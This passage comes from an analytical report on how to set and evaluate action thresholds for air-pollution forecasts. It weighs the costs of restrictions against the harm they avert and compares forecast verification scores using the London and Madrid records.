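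One solution, used in *Statistical post-processing of heat index ensemble forecasts* (2020), is to act whenever the forecast probability exceeds the cost-loss ratio, without tuning the threshold. Poor calibration then lowers the measured value.

Another way to set the threshold is to tune it on earlier years. In *Interpretation of Probabilistic Surface Ozone Forecasts*, Balashov, Huff and Thompson (2023) trained an ozone model for Philadelphia on data from 2000 to 2011, compared four ways of setting the threshold on 2012–14 and tested the result on 2015–18. A threshold equal to the base rate performed best in the tuning years, and the forecasts made with it generally compared well with those of the national model and of human experts.

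Balashov and colleagues properly separated tuning from testing, but other cities shouldn't adopt their threshold without checking their own costs. They judged thresholds by H − F, which is the value for a user whose cost-loss ratio equals the base rate. If cleaner traffic halved the number of peaks, this method would roughly halve the threshold, even if restrictions still cost as much and prevented as much harm per peak.

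The evaluator should first report the realised value at the authority's own ratio, with the potential value beside it. If the gap between the two is large and similar from year to year, recalibrating the forecasts should close much of it.

### Objections to the cost-loss rule

Any action threshold implies a price on an asthma attack or a death, though some people object to setting one. A city that pays €1 million for a restriction at a 10% chance of a peak is acting as if the harm it could prevent were worth at least €10 million. Officials who don't want to state a price can choose the threshold directly by saying at what chance of a peak they would rather restrict traffic than take the risk. Richardson describes a similar method in which people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble.

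Inferring the threshold from a city's record is harder. A threshold of 50% means that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, but the two can still differ in number. The selective system above, used with a threshold just under 50%, produces 18 misses and 12 false alarms, although it is perfectly calibrated. Taggart and colleagues warn against estimating a service's priorities from the ratio of its errors.

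The rule also minimises average costs, but an authority may worry more about one disastrous episode than about many small expenses. Richardson therefore replaces money with *utility*, a measure of how good or bad each outcome is for the decision-maker. If officials consider a €10 million loss 15 times as bad as a €1 million expense, and the restriction would prevent all of the loss, they should act when the probability of a peak reaches 1/15, or about 7%, instead of 10%. This can justify more restrictions, but however much officials fear a disaster, it can't justify one that costs €1 million and prevents at most €500,000 of harm, because the city would be worse off for acting whether or not a peak comes.

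The most serious objection to using the simple model for air pollution is that it treats each day separately. When still air lasts for several days, a restriction today may also reduce tomorrow's harm, and the authority can include that reduction in the preventable loss. If a €1 million restriction prevents €2 million of harm today and, on average, another €0.5 million tomorrow, the threshold falls from 50% to 40%.

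Other links between days raise the threshold. If the public will accept only ten days of restrictions a year, the authority has to save them for the days when they will help most. Flores and colleagues therefore distinguish such quotas from independent decisions. If using one of the ten days today means losing an expected saving of €0.5 million later, the real cost of acting rises from €1 million to €1.5 million, and the threshold rises from 10% to 15%.

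False alarms can also affect later days by reducing trust. Taggart and colleagues cite a 2015 study by LeClerc and Joslyn which suggests that false alarms damage trust only moderately, and that including a well-explained probability in the forecast has a stronger positive effect. A city that publishes the probability behind each restriction might therefore be able to tolerate more false alarms than one that announces only the restriction.

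When the measures depend on earlier days, as Madrid's do, adjusting a single day's costs may not be enough. The authority can instead compare whole plans, such as a speed limit today and a ban tomorrow if the air stays still. It would average each plan's cost over all the simulated versions of the coming days and choose the plan with the lowest average. This requires forecasts that link each day to the next, and the evaluator would have to score the costs of whole episodes, which are even rarer than peak days.

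## Estimating the costs of restrictions, false alarms and misses

The share of a peak's harm that a restriction averts is the hardest to estimate of the three figures that set the action threshold. Estimates from two studies of emergency measures in Santiago de Chile differ so widely that one implies a usable threshold and the other implies that the city should never act.

### What a restriction costs

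In January 2018, Seoul made buses and the subway free at rush hour on three days of heavy smog. Each day cost about 5 billion won, and traffic fell by 1.8%, 1.7% and 2.4%, according to HanCinema's *Seoul City Stands to Lose W25 Billion from Free Rides*. The Korea Herald's *‘Free’ public transit program fails to deliver* reported that about 23,000 more people than usual took the subway on the first morning, a rise of 2.1%. A newspaper article quoted in *Disingenuous attack on #freetransit ignores auto subsidy* (2018) estimated that the policy avoided 800 kg of fine dust per day, at 6 million won (about $5,500) per kilogram. The city dropped the free rides after two months.

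Most of the 5 billion won was not a loss to society, because nearly all the passengers would have travelled anyway and they kept the fares the city lost. An authority estimating the effect on its budget should count the full amount. To judge whether the measure is worthwhile for the city as a whole, it should count only the resources used, such as extra trains, drivers' time and cancelled work.

Published figures often mix real resource costs with transfers. Free public transport cost the Paris region about €4 million a day in December 2016, according to The Local's *Cost of making Paris public transport free hits €16 million and counting* (2016). That figure includes extra services, which use real resources, but also lost ticket sales, tolls and parking fees, which are mostly transfers. It leaves out drivers' lost time, although the region had banned half the cars. Fines from a similar ban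 in 2014 brought in only €90,000, so they hardly reduce the total.

The cost to the decision-maker also depends on who pays. When the Paris police prefect restricted traffic on 1 October 1997, the state paid for free public transport, at an estimated 16 million francs (€2.4 million) a day, according to Chabert's *Question écrite n° 5186*. An official who doesn't pay for a restriction will tend to set the action threshold too low. According to DREAL Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes' *Episodes de pollution* (2025), French law now requires local transport authorities to offer reduced or free fares when a pollution peak triggers driving restrictions, so the estimated cost of a ban in France should include the lost fare revenue. During the peak of May 2026, the Paris region sold a day pass for €5.10 instead of making travel free, according to Île-de-France Mobilités' *Pollution peak of 28-29 May 2026* (2026).

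The largest cost of a driving ban is probably drivers' time. Suppose 100,000 people leave their cars at home and each spends 40 minutes longer travelling. At €12 an hour, the lost time costs €800,000. If firms also lose 1,500 days of van use at €100 each, and extra buses and trains cost €50,000, the total is €1 million. These figures are illustrative, but a city could get real ones from a travel survey and its vehicle register.

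Closing factories costs more. In *Significant benefits of pollution alerts for cleaner air and better health*, Dai, Qian and colleagues (2026) describe how China's alerts make steel mills, chemical plants and other firms cut production at short notice. The firms lose output, pay to stop and restart equipment, and leave workers idle. Small firms suffer most because they have less money in reserve.

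### How much restrictions clean the air

Santiago limits driving, wood heating and other sources of pollution when it declares an episode. *Effects of Short-Term Measures to Curb Air Pollution* (Mullins and Bharadwaj, 2015) compared episode days with similar days before the policy was fully in force. It found that declaring an episode cut particle levels by about 20% and reduced deaths among the elderly.

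A decade later, Dominguez, Hoffmann and Medina-Pulido (2025), in *The Impacts of Air Quality Critical Episodes*, found that daily PM10 and PM2.5 fell by only about 4%. The 95% interval for daily PM2.5 runs from a fall of about 11% to a rise of 3%, so it includes zero but excludes a 20% fall. Between 08:00 and 20:00, however, PM2.5 fell by about 9%. They used winter days from 2009 to 2015 and a *regression discontinuity*, which compares days just above and just below the pollution index level at which the city is supposed to declare an episode. These days should differ only in the restrictions.

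The newer design better separates the effect of the episodes from other changes over the years. But it measures that effect only near the lowest trigger level, with fewer than 200 days of data. The city also often departed from its rule, so crossing the trigger level raised the chance of an episode by only 29 percentage points. Both results could be right if most of the effect comes from the stricter measures used in severe episodes.

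In Los Ángeles, another Chilean city, *Wood-Burning Restrictions and Indoor Air Pollution* (Concha and Rivera, 2024) similarly found that banning wood heaters all day cut particles by about 35%, while banning them only from 18:00 to midnight had no effect. The 35% estimate is based on 19 days, 12 of them in 2018. It may also be too high, because it compares the days before and after a ban begins, and very polluted days tend to be followed by cleaner ones.

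The largest effects come from northern China. Dai and colleagues studied alerts in 57 cities from 2018 to 2022. For each city, they trained a machine-learning model on days without alerts, then used it to estimate what pollution would have been on alert days without the measures. Measured PM2.5 was 38% lower than this estimate on average, and NO2 was 15% lower. Red alerts reduced pollution no more than orange ones, perhaps because cities declare them late, when most of the controls are already in force.

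These estimates depend on a correction, because a model trained only on days without alerts has too few severe episodes to learn from and predicts too little pollution when one occurs. Dai and colleagues therefore scaled its predictions using data from 2013 to 2016, when alerts were rare. When they tested the correction on the later part of that period, the predictions for most cities were off by no more than 10%. But emissions fell a lot afterwards, and if the correction was too large for 2018–2022, the estimates overstate the alerts' effect.

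Ho and Kim (2023), in *Ineffective implementation of emergency reduction measures against high concentrations of particulate matter*, examined 33 days of emergency measures in Seoul up to March 2021 and found almost no change in traffic. The driving rules were compulsory only for staff of public institutions, about 50,000 people in a city of 9.55 million. In Ho and Kim's simulations, the city's own emissions caused only 12–21% of its PM2.5, so even stopping every source in Seoul would have left most of the pollution in place. The measures lowered PM2.5 by less than 2 µg/m³ in these simulations. Earlier modelling had suggested a reduction of 30%, which shows how risky it is to assume that everyone complies.

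Timing also limited what Seoul could achieve. Ho and Kim judged that the city acted on time on 11 of the 33 days and late on 15. On the other seven, pollution stayed below the official trigger, so each was either a false alarm or a success. Most were probably false alarms, since the measures had so little effect. One of the seven was 15 January 2018, the first day of free transport. The city missed six more days, but pollution fell below the trigger within a day. The late responses mattered more, because those episodes lasted three to five days.

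Driving bans elsewhere have had mixed results. Dai and colleagues cite studies that found a 10–20% fall in PM2.5 during Beijing's first red alert, in December 2015, and no significant fall in particles when Delhi allowed cars with odd and even number plates to drive on alternate days. For a city like Madrid, where the measures target NO2, the roughly 25% fall in NO2 on Beijing's alert days is more relevant. But Beijing took about half its cars off the road, whereas Madrid's second scenario bans only those without a label.

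Drivers can also shift their trips outside the hours of a ban. In February 2003, Milan banned nearly all vehicles from 08:00 to 20:00. After 20:00, both traffic and pollution were significantly higher than on the previous evening, according to a study cited in *Effects of environmental alerts and pre-emergencies on pollutant concentrations in Santiago, Chile*. Measuring pollution only during the hours of a ban will overstate its benefit.

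### From cleaner air to harm averted

To estimate deaths, Dai and colleagues assume that each additional 10 µg/m³ of PM2.5 raises the day's deaths by 0.65%. Take a city where 70 people die on an ordinary day with PM2.5 at 20 µg/m³. On a peak day at 60 µg/m³, the formula gives about 1.8 extra deaths. If the authority values each death averted at €3 million, the peak does €5.5 million of harm. (Counting illness would raise this figure. Valuing only the months of life lost might lower it, since some of those who die were already very ill.)

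A 20% cut in PM2.5 averts more than 20% of this harm, because it lowers the concentration from 60 to 48 µg/m³, and this 12 µg/m³ reduction is 30% of the 40 µg/m³ that the peak added. If a restriction costs €1 million, the effects measured in Chile and China give very different thresholds.

| Fall in PM2.5 | Share of the peak's harm averted | Value of the harm averted | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
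| 38% (Dai and colleagues) | 57% | €3.2 million | 32% |
| 20% (Mullins and Bharadwaj) | 30% | €1.7 million | 60% |
| 4% (Dominguez and colleagues) | 6% | €0.3 million | None |

The first threshold is too low for a real city because it pairs a cost of €1 million with the effect of the Chinese measures, which included factory closures and would cost far more. Estimates of cost and effect have to be for the same package of measures.

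The table also omits any benefit from restrictions imposed on a false alarm. The health formula has no jump at the official threshold, so cutting pollution from 49 µg/m³ helps almost as much as cutting it from 51. Suppose PM2.5 averages 30 µg/m³ when a forecast peak does not occur. A 20% cut then still averts €0.82 million of harm. The restriction is worthwhile if p × 1.67 + (1 − p) × 0.82 is greater than 1, where p is the chance of a peak and the amounts are in millions of euros. The probability needed to justify a restriction therefore falls from 60% to about 21%.

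When harm rises steadily with concentration, restrictions can reduce harm even on false-alarm days, so an evaluator should estimate their benefit on those days as well as on peak days. If the benefits are nearly equal on both kinds of day, the probability of crossing the official threshold matters less than the expected concentration, and a permanent measure may be better than an emergency one.

### Warnings without restrictions

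A warning that restricts nobody costs little, so a low action threshold may suit it. The best evidence on the benefits of such warnings comes from Toronto, where Chen and colleagues followed 2.6 million residents from 2003 to 2012 and compared similarly polluted days with and without alerts. Public Health Ontario's *Air pollution alerts without enforceable actions may be inadequate* (2018) reports that alerts were associated with about 25% fewer emergency visits for asthma, or 4.7 fewer per million people per day (about 12 a day across the study population). Alerts had no detectable effect on deaths from heart or lung disease.

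The researchers examined many outcomes and couldn't rule out that the asthma result was due to chance. They also didn't measure whether people stayed indoors. Toronto issued alerts on 62 days, but pollution passed the trigger level on only 41, so at least 21 of the alert days were false alarms.

Public Health Ontario contrasts this with Santiago, where it says enforceable measures may prevent 20 deaths per million people per day. That can't be right for the whole population, because in a city where six in every 1,000 people die each year, only about 16 per million die on an average day from all causes. The figure may refer to the elderly, the group in which Mullins and Bharadwaj found fewer deaths.

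Alerts alone seem to do little to reduce traffic. In South Korea, Jo and Kim found that people travelled more by bus when the authorities issued an alert but used their own cars as much as before. Warnings can also discourage cleaner travel. They reduced cycling in Sydney by 14–35%, according to research cited by Dai and colleagues. An authority should therefore value a warning by how much it reduces people's exposure, and assume no reduction in emissions unless it has measured one.

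### Pricing the loss of trust

Dai and colleagues cite studies of "alert fatigue", in which the public stops responding to repeated warnings. But the fear of false alarms often rests on assumption. In *Are Hourly PM2.5 Forecasts Sufficiently Accurate to Plan Your Day?*, Berlinghieri, Burt and colleagues (2024) tested six forecasts for 30 US urban areas in the 2023 fire season. NASA's model caught 77% of the high-pollution days, more than any other, but only one in 12 of its high-pollution predictions was correct. They suggest that users might lose confidence in such a forecast, but they didn't study users.

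However, according to a study of repeated hurricane evacuation orders, false alarms need not destroy trust if people understand the reasons for them. LeClerc and Joslyn also found only moderate damage to trust in the experiment mentioned earlier. Neither study examined driving bans, which burden people more than a weather warning does and may make them lose patience sooner.

An authority can still test how much a loss of trust would change the threshold for imposing restrictions. Suppose each false alarm reduces compliance enough that each of the next five restrictions averts 2% less harm. If a restriction normally averts €1.7 million in harm, the lost trust costs about €170,000. In the simple rule, this raises the threshold from 60% to 64%. If each of the five restrictions averted 10% less harm, the threshold would be 73%. A missed peak may also damage trust. If that damage costs another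 €170,000, the 64% threshold falls to 58%.

Seoul's free rides suggest that a measure can also lose public support when the forecast is correct. Critics attacked the rides mainly for costing a lot and achieving little.

### When different people pay and benefit

A restriction can benefit some groups more than others, which its average effect doesn't show. In Santiago, Dominguez and colleagues found that poorer residents breathe more particles, yet declaring episodes helped them less. PM2.5 fell by about 20% at the monitoring station in the most educated neighbourhood, which they treat as the best-off, but most stations in poorer areas showed no clear change. The station in the most educated neighbourhood is also at the highest altitude, so local winds may explain part of the difference.

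Some authorities may want to give more weight to losses among poorer people. Suppose half of a restriction's €1 million cost falls on low-income households, and the authority counts their losses double. The weighted cost is then €1.5 million. If the same households receive half of the €1.7 million benefit, also counted double, the threshold stays at about 60%. If they receive only a fifth of it, the threshold rises to about 75%. The weights matter only when a group's share of the costs differs from its share of the benefits.

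The choice of measure also changes who pays. Free transport spreads the cost over taxpayers instead of placing it on owners of old cars. Gibson (2018) points out that it particularly helps people on low incomes who might otherwise have to walk in the polluted air.

### The forecaster's losses and the public's

People who issue warnings have their own reasons to fear false alarms. Economou, Stephenson and colleagues (2016), in *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings*, illustrate the possible consequences with rain forecasts for Devon, England. They wrote one table of losses for a typical member of the public and another for a forecaster, who suffers embarrassment rather than damage. The four numbers in each cell below are the losses if the rain turns out to be very low, low, medium or high.

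| Warning | End user's losses | Forecaster's losses |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0, 70, 88, 100 | 0, 10, 70, 100 |
| Yellow | 4, 38, 46, 52 | 20, 0, 10, 70 |
| Amber | 12, 28, 31, 34 | 50, 10, 0, 10 |
| Red | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 70, 40, 20, 0 |

The best warning is the one with the lowest expected loss. Suppose the chances of the four outcomes are 30%, 20%, 20% and 30%. Red then has a slightly lower expected loss than amber for the end user (25.0 against 25.6), but a much higher one for the forecaster (33 against 20). The forecaster should issue a red warning only if the chance of high rain is above two-thirds, because the loss from red is 10 points lower than from amber if high rain comes and at least 20 points higher if it doesn't.

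The Devon forecasts were never that certain. Economou and colleagues sorted them into eight levels of predicted rain. The top three levels led to a red warning with the end user's table, but none did with the forecaster's. The tool that the UK's Met Office used to guide its warnings gave results closer to those from the forecaster's table, and would have given only one red warning in the winter of 2013–14.

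The loss tables are hypothetical, so they don't prove that real forecasters warn too rarely. The end user's table also assumes that acting on a red warning prevents all the damage. If it prevented only 20%, as a weak driving ban might, the four losses in the red row would be 25, 81, 95 and 105. Each is higher than the loss with a green warning, so the end user would never want a red warning either. The exercise is still a good reason to publish the loss table behind a restriction, so that residents can see whether the city is protecting their health or its own reputation.

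### Working without agreed figures

If officials can't agree on a cost-loss ratio, the evaluator can report results over a plausible range. Suppose a restriction costs between €0.8 and €1.2 million and averts between €1.5 and €3 million of harm. The ratio then lies between 27% and 80%. Of the two forecasting systems compared in the previous section, the selective one is better up to 50%, and above that neither saves anything, so the city can choose the selective system without agreeing on a ratio.

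The evaluator can also estimate a ratio from past decisions. They list the forecast probability for each past day and whether the authority acted, then find the probability at which it acted about half the time. If the forecasts were calibrated, this probability is the ratio implied by the authority's behaviour. That ratio may reflect political pressure or fear of embarrassment, so it is better used as a starting point for discussion than as a target.

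The same calculation works for a proposed rule. Stadlober, Hörmann and Pfeiler (2008), in *Quality and performance of a PM10 daily forecasting model*, forecast the next day's PM10 for Graz, Klagenfurt and Bolzano, three Alpine-basin cities that restricted traffic in winter. The daily limit was 50 µg/m³, but they suggested banning traffic only when the forecast exceeded 75. Their model predicts the square root of the concentration, with a typical error of 1.09 in Graz when the weather is known. For a forecast of 75, the predicted square root is 8.66. The square root of the limit is 7.07, about 1.5 typical errors lower, so the chance of exceeding the limit is about 93%.

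Errors in real weather forecasts lower that chance. Over two winters in Graz, PM10 exceeded 50 on 55 of the 62 days with a forecast above 75, or 89%. This average includes forecasts well above 75, so the chance at exactly 75 was probably lower. Even so, the rule makes sense only if a ban costs nearly as much as the harm it would prevent. The rule also misses many days above the limit. It would have led to 39 justified bans in the winter of 2005–06, while Graz typically had 83 to 106 winter days a year above the limit.

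Stadlober and colleagues also weighted forecast errors by their effect on the decision. Their quality function scores each forecast from 0 to 1 and penalises errors most when the forecast and the measurement fall on opposite sides of 50. If PM10 is 45, a forecast of 50 scores 0.92 and a forecast of 51 only 0.74. A forecast of 55 when the measured value is 22 is rated "very bad". A forecast of 120 when the measured value is 170 has a larger error but is rated "good", because both values warrant action.

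This is a sensible way to judge a point forecast, but the function conflicts with the proposed ban rule. It penalises false alarms and misses equally, whereas a trigger of 75 implies that false alarms are much worse. It also puts the decision boundary at 50, so a forecast of 60 before a measurement of 70 gets a good rating even though the city would not have acted. Stadlober and colleagues mention that the penalties could be unequal. An authority could set them from its own costs and place the boundary at the forecast that triggers a ban. Under the simple rule, if a €1 million restriction averts €1.7 million of harm, an unnecessary ban loses €1 million and a missed one loses €0.7 million, so the penalties for false alarms and misses should be in a ratio of about 3 to 2.

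## Choosing a yes/no measure that fits the costs

Once an authority has set an action threshold, each forecast becomes a warning or no warning, and each day counts as a hit, a false alarm, a miss or a correct non-warning. Many measures combine the counts of these four outcomes into one number. Each measure weights false alarms against misses, usually implicitly, so an evaluator who picks one out of habit may choose the wrong forecast for the city's costs.

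The real price follows from the cost-loss ratio r. In units of the preventable loss, each false alarm costs r more than a perfect forecast would have, and each miss costs 1 − r more:

Avoidable loss = r × false alarms + (1 − r) × misses

At a ratio of 10%, one miss is as bad as nine false alarms. At 50% the two errors are equally bad, and at 80% one false alarm is as bad as four misses.

### London's record

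Fuller and colleagues compared 449 of London's one-day-ahead forecasts, from February 2018 to April 2019, with measurements. They counted a day as an episode if pollution reached a given band at one background station (away from busy roads) and at one other station. For the "moderate" band they published these counts:

| | Moderate pollution measured | Not measured |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate pollution forecast | 44 | 43 |
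| Not forecast | 1 | 361 |

The forecast's accuracy, or the share of days on which it was right, is 90.2%. Never warning would have scored 90.0%, so by this measure the service was hardly worth running. Its relative economic value depends on the user's cost-loss ratio. The value is about 0.87 at a ratio of 10%, which might apply to a school that can easily move sports lessons indoors, and about 0.02 at 50%, which might apply to a city with an expensive driving ban.

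The count of one miss is too low because the table covers only the forecasts of moderate pollution. There were 88 of these (44 + 43 + 1). The "miss" was 22 April 2019, when the service forecast moderate pollution and the stations measured high. The other 361 days are the 356 forecasts of low pollution and the five of high pollution, regardless of what the stations measured. On 3 March 2018, for example, all three forecast providers predicted low pollution and the stations measured high, yet the table includes it among the quiet days.

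Other tables in the same study make a recount possible. The stations measured moderate or worse pollution on 63 days. The service had forecast moderate pollution on 45 of them and high pollution on five, which leaves 13 days when it had forecast low. The published scores for the low forecasts also imply 13. For moderate or worse pollution, the record is therefore about 50 hits, 43 false alarms, 13 misses and 343 quiet days. (The figures are approximate, partly because the measured bands add up to 452 days instead of 449.)

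This changes one of the study's conclusions. Fuller and colleagues write that the service missed almost no episodes, or two when they include roadside episodes, but the same recount gives about 16 missed episodes.

The "high" band has the same problem. Including roadside episodes, the service forecast high pollution on five days and was right on one. The stations also measured high pollution on three other days, although the published table shows no misses. Counting those three days as misses, the accuracy is 98.4%, against 99.1% for never warning. On three of the four false-alarm days, a station in London or just outside it did measure high pollution, so the false alarms weren't as bad as they look.

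### What each measure assumes about costs

The table applies the common measures to both sets of counts. "Peaks" here means days with moderate or worse pollution in the recount.

| Measure | Formula | As published | Recount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (hits + quiet days) / all days | 90.2% | 87.5% |
| Hit rate (H) | hits / peaks | 97.8% | 79.4% |
| False alarm rate (F) | false alarms / days without a peak | 10.6% | 11.1% |
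| False alarm ratio | false alarms / warnings | 49.4% | 46.2% |
| Critical success index (CSI) | hits / (hits + false alarms + misses) | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| F1 | 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses) | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Peirce skill score | H − F | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| SEDI | Given below | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Economic value at a ratio of 10% | Given earlier | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Economic value at a ratio of 50% | Given earlier | 0.02 | 0.11 |

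Accuracy counts a false alarm and a miss as equally bad, so it suits only a cost-loss ratio of 50%. People have known since 1884 that it misleads when events are rare. That year John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, reported that more than 96% of his tornado forecasts were right. He had 28 hits, 72 false alarms, 23 misses and 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado. His critics pointed out that he would have been right 98.2% of the time if he had never forecast a tornado. Ebert and Milne (2022) retell the story in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*.

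Finley's forecasts could have been useful even though the critics were right about their accuracy. For someone whose cost of taking shelter was a tenth of the loss it would prevent, the forecasts had an economic value of 0.39. If shelter cost half the loss, following the forecasts would have cost more than ignoring them.

The hit rate and the two false alarm measures each reflect only one kind of error, so a forecaster can get a perfect hit rate by warning every day or a false alarm rate of zero by never warning. Evaluators also need to distinguish the false alarm rate from the false alarm ratio. In London the rate was 11% and the ratio 46%, because quiet days far outnumbered warnings.

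#### The critical success index and F1

The CSI leaves out days when a peak was neither forecast nor observed, so a forecaster who never warns scores zero. Hewson uses it to define the "deterministic limit", the lead time at which hits equal misses and false alarms combined and the index falls to 0.5. By the recount, London's forecasts were already slightly past that limit one day ahead.

Fuller and colleagues call the CSI the "Gilbert skill score", after one of Finley's critics. Many forecasters use that name for a different score, which removes the hits expected by luck. If London had issued its 93 warnings on random days, about 93 × 63 / 449 = 13 would have been hits. Subtracting 13 from the top and bottom of the CSI reduces it from 0.47 to 0.40. With the published counts, it falls from 0.50 to about 0.45. London's score is comparable with another city's only if both use the same version.

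F1, a measure from machine learning, is the harmonic mean of the hit rate (recall) and the share of warnings that are right (precision). It always ranks forecasts in the same order as the CSI, because the CSI equals F1 / (2 − F1).

Both measures imply an action threshold. Adding a warning on a day when the chance of a peak is p adds, on average, p to the hits and 1 − p to the false alarms. The CSI's denominator is the number of peaks plus the number of false alarms, so it also grows by 1 − p. The extra warning therefore improves the CSI if p / (1 − p) is greater than the current CSI. At a CSI of 0.5, an extra warning improves the score whenever the chance of a peak is above one third.

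Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved the matching result for F1. With calibrated probabilities, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the highest F1 the forecast can reach, so it is never above 50%. Neither measure can therefore reflect the costs of an authority whose restrictions are worthwhile only above 60%.

The implied threshold also depends on how good the forecast is instead of on what errors cost. Maximising F1 means warning at a 33% chance of a peak if the forecast's best F1 is 0.67, but at 10% if it is 0.2. Lipton and colleagues show that when a forecast contains no information, warning every day maximises F1. In a city with peaks on 3% of days, this would score 0.06 and mean restricting traffic all year. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) proposes a replacement with a similar weakness, since its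 best threshold is half the precision.

Comparing CSI scores between places can also mislead. Fuller and colleagues compare London's 0.5 with 0.21 for France's ozone forecasts and conclude that the French system had less skill. Suppose two systems both detect 80% of peaks and raise false alarms on 10% of other days. If peaks occur on 14% of days, the CSI is 0.50, and if they occur on 3% of days, it is 0.19. The French score could therefore be lower simply because the French events were rarer.

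#### The Peirce skill score

Ebert and Milne argue that the Peirce score, the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, is the only adequate skill score for rare and severe events. It gives zero to any forecast that contains no information, including a constant forecast. They also show that it compares the successes due to skill with those of a perfect forecaster.

But the Peirce score is also the economic value for a user whose cost-loss ratio equals the base rate, so it too assumes a fixed weighting of misses against false alarms. If peaks occur on 14% of days, one miss counts as much as six false alarms, which may be fair for a public warning. If they occur in 0.3% of hours, as in Madrid, one miss counts as much as 332 false alarms. That might suit a tornado warning, but it doesn't suit a driving ban that prevents only a small part of the harm.

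#### SEDI

Most of these measures shrink towards zero as the event gets rarer, so a low score may reflect the event more than the forecast. Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, designed the symmetric extremal dependence index to avoid this:

SEDI = ln[F(1 − H) / (H(1 − F))] / ln[F(1 − F) × H(1 − H)]

It is 1 for a nearly perfect forecast and 0 for a random one. For rare events, it reflects how quickly hits disappear as the threshold rises. Researchers still use it this way. *PARDIG* (2026), which estimates rainfall from satellite data, reports it for thresholds of up to 25 mm an hour.

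Ferro and Stephenson say the forecaster should first adjust the forecasts so that warnings are as frequent as peaks, a condition evaluators can easily overlook. London issued 93 warnings for 63 peaks, so its SEDI of 0.83 doesn't properly measure how its skill would hold up for rarer events. The adjustment hides any tendency to warn too often, so the evaluator should report the original ratio of warnings to peaks (about 1.5 for London) beside the index. SEDI is undefined if any of the four counts is zero, which is common when there are few peaks.

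SEDI uses only H and F, so it does not account for the base rate. This helps when comparing years with different numbers of peaks, but it makes the index a poor guide to whether a forecast is worth using. The two systems in the example above, with hit rates of 80% and false alarm rates of 10%, both have a SEDI of about 0.85. At a cost-loss ratio of 20%, the economic value is 0.65 in the city with peaks on 14% of days, but about zero in the city with peaks on 3% of days because four out of five warnings there are false alarms.

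SEDI doesn't give errors a fixed weight either. Ferro and Stephenson explain that under every yes/no measure, a forecaster scores best by warning whenever the probability of the event exceeds some threshold, and that for SEDI this threshold is a complicated function of all four counts.

An authority that knows its cost-loss ratio can calculate the avoidable loss or the economic value directly, so it needs none of these substitutes. An evaluator who doesn't know the ratio should publish the four counts so that any reader can calculate the loss for their own ratio.

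### Warning only when the providers agree

London's service combines forecasts from three providers and normally issues the most pessimistic. Fuller and colleagues found that its forecasts of moderate pollution scored 0.70 when all three providers predicted it, 0.57 when two did, and 0.13 when only one did.

The scores are close to probabilities. They imply that moderate or worse pollution followed on about 22 of the 30 days when all three providers predicted it (about 73%), 20 of the 35 when two did (57%) and 3 of the 23 when only one did (13%). After a forecast of low pollution, the chance of an episode was about 4%.

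Fuller and colleagues suggest warning only when at least two providers agree, which would raise the score from 0.50 to 0.63. They add that the number of missed episodes would stay the same, but the three episodes that only one provider predicted would become misses. The full effect of each rule, keeping the five forecasts of high pollution as warnings throughout, is:

| Rule | Hits | False alarms | Misses | CSI | Cheapest rule at ratios of |
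|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn if any provider predicts an episode | 50 | 43 | 13 | 0.47 | 4–13% |
| Warn if at least two agree | 47 | 23 | 16 | 0.55 | 13–57% |
| Warn only if all three agree | 27 | 8 | 36 | 0.38 | 57–77% |
| Never warn | 0 | 0 | 63 | 0 | Above 77% |

The boundaries come from the extra warnings that each rule adds. Moving from two providers to one adds 23 warnings and three hits, so it pays only if the ratio is below 3/23, or 13%. (Below 4%, it would be cheapest to warn every day.)

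The London service only sends out information, so its present rule is probably a good one. If a warning restricted traffic and the ratio were between 27% and 80%, as in the example in the previous section, one of the stricter rules would be better. The middle rule has the highest CSI whatever a city's ratio is, but it would be the wrong choice for a city with a ratio of 65%.

These boundaries are rough because the 13% comes from only 23 forecasts and could easily be anywhere from 5% to 32%. Episodes that last several days make the uncertainty even larger.

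### Ten forecasting models for Madrid

The most detailed comparison of probabilistic forecasts for Madrid's NO2 shows how much the choice of measure can matter. In their 2020 preprint, Pérez Vasseur and Aznarte tested ten models on data from the Escuelas Aguirre station from January 2013 to November 2017. They divided the data into five parts and tested the models on each in turn. They scored the full distributions with the CRPS and counted a peak as forecast when the predicted probability of exceeding 180 µg/m³ was above 50%.

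| Model | CRPS (µg/m³) | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosted trees (QGB) | 9.5 | 73 | 23 |
| Linear regression plus boosted trees (QGBL) | 9.5 | 92 | 67 |
| Natural gradient boosting | 10.0 | 4 | 3 |
| Linear regression plus nearest neighbours | 10.0 | 36 | 46 |
| Distributional forests | 10.3 | 3 | 0 |
| Linear regression plus random forests | 10.4 | 24 | 55 |
| Nearest neighbours | 10.7 | 0 | 0 |
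| Neural network | 10.8 | 131 | 219 |
| Quantile linear regression | 10.9 | 18 | 50 |
| Random forests | 12.2 | 0 | 0 |

Gradient boosting, the method behind QGB, builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Pérez Vasseur and Aznarte prefer QGB because it ties for the best CRPS and has a good ratio of hits to false alarms. The neural network ranks eighth on the CRPS but detects almost twice as many peaks as QGB.

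#### What the 50% rule tests

The chance of exceeding 180 µg/m³ is above 50% exactly when the median forecast is above 180. The rule therefore uses only the median of each distribution. A model that forecast only those medians would have produced the same hits and false alarms, so the counts give no evidence that the probabilistic part of the forecast helps to find peaks.

The rule also hides the fact that the distributions from QGB, QGBL, the neural network and quantile linear regression were too narrow. Pérez Vasseur and Aznarte noticed this but called it "not detrimental" because they were interested in predicting peaks. Narrow distributions do no harm at a threshold of 50%, but as the calibration section showed, they can stop an authority that acts at 10% from responding to a real risk.

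Acting at a probability of 50% also implies that a false alarm costs as much as a miss. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes 50% as the default threshold, appropriate when the two errors cost about the same and the two outcomes are about equally common. If the probabilities are calibrated, only the costs matter, because the probabilities already reflect how rare peaks are. Pérez Vasseur and Aznarte themselves say that a false alarm might cost much more than a miss, depending on the decision-maker, in which case the threshold should be higher than 50%.

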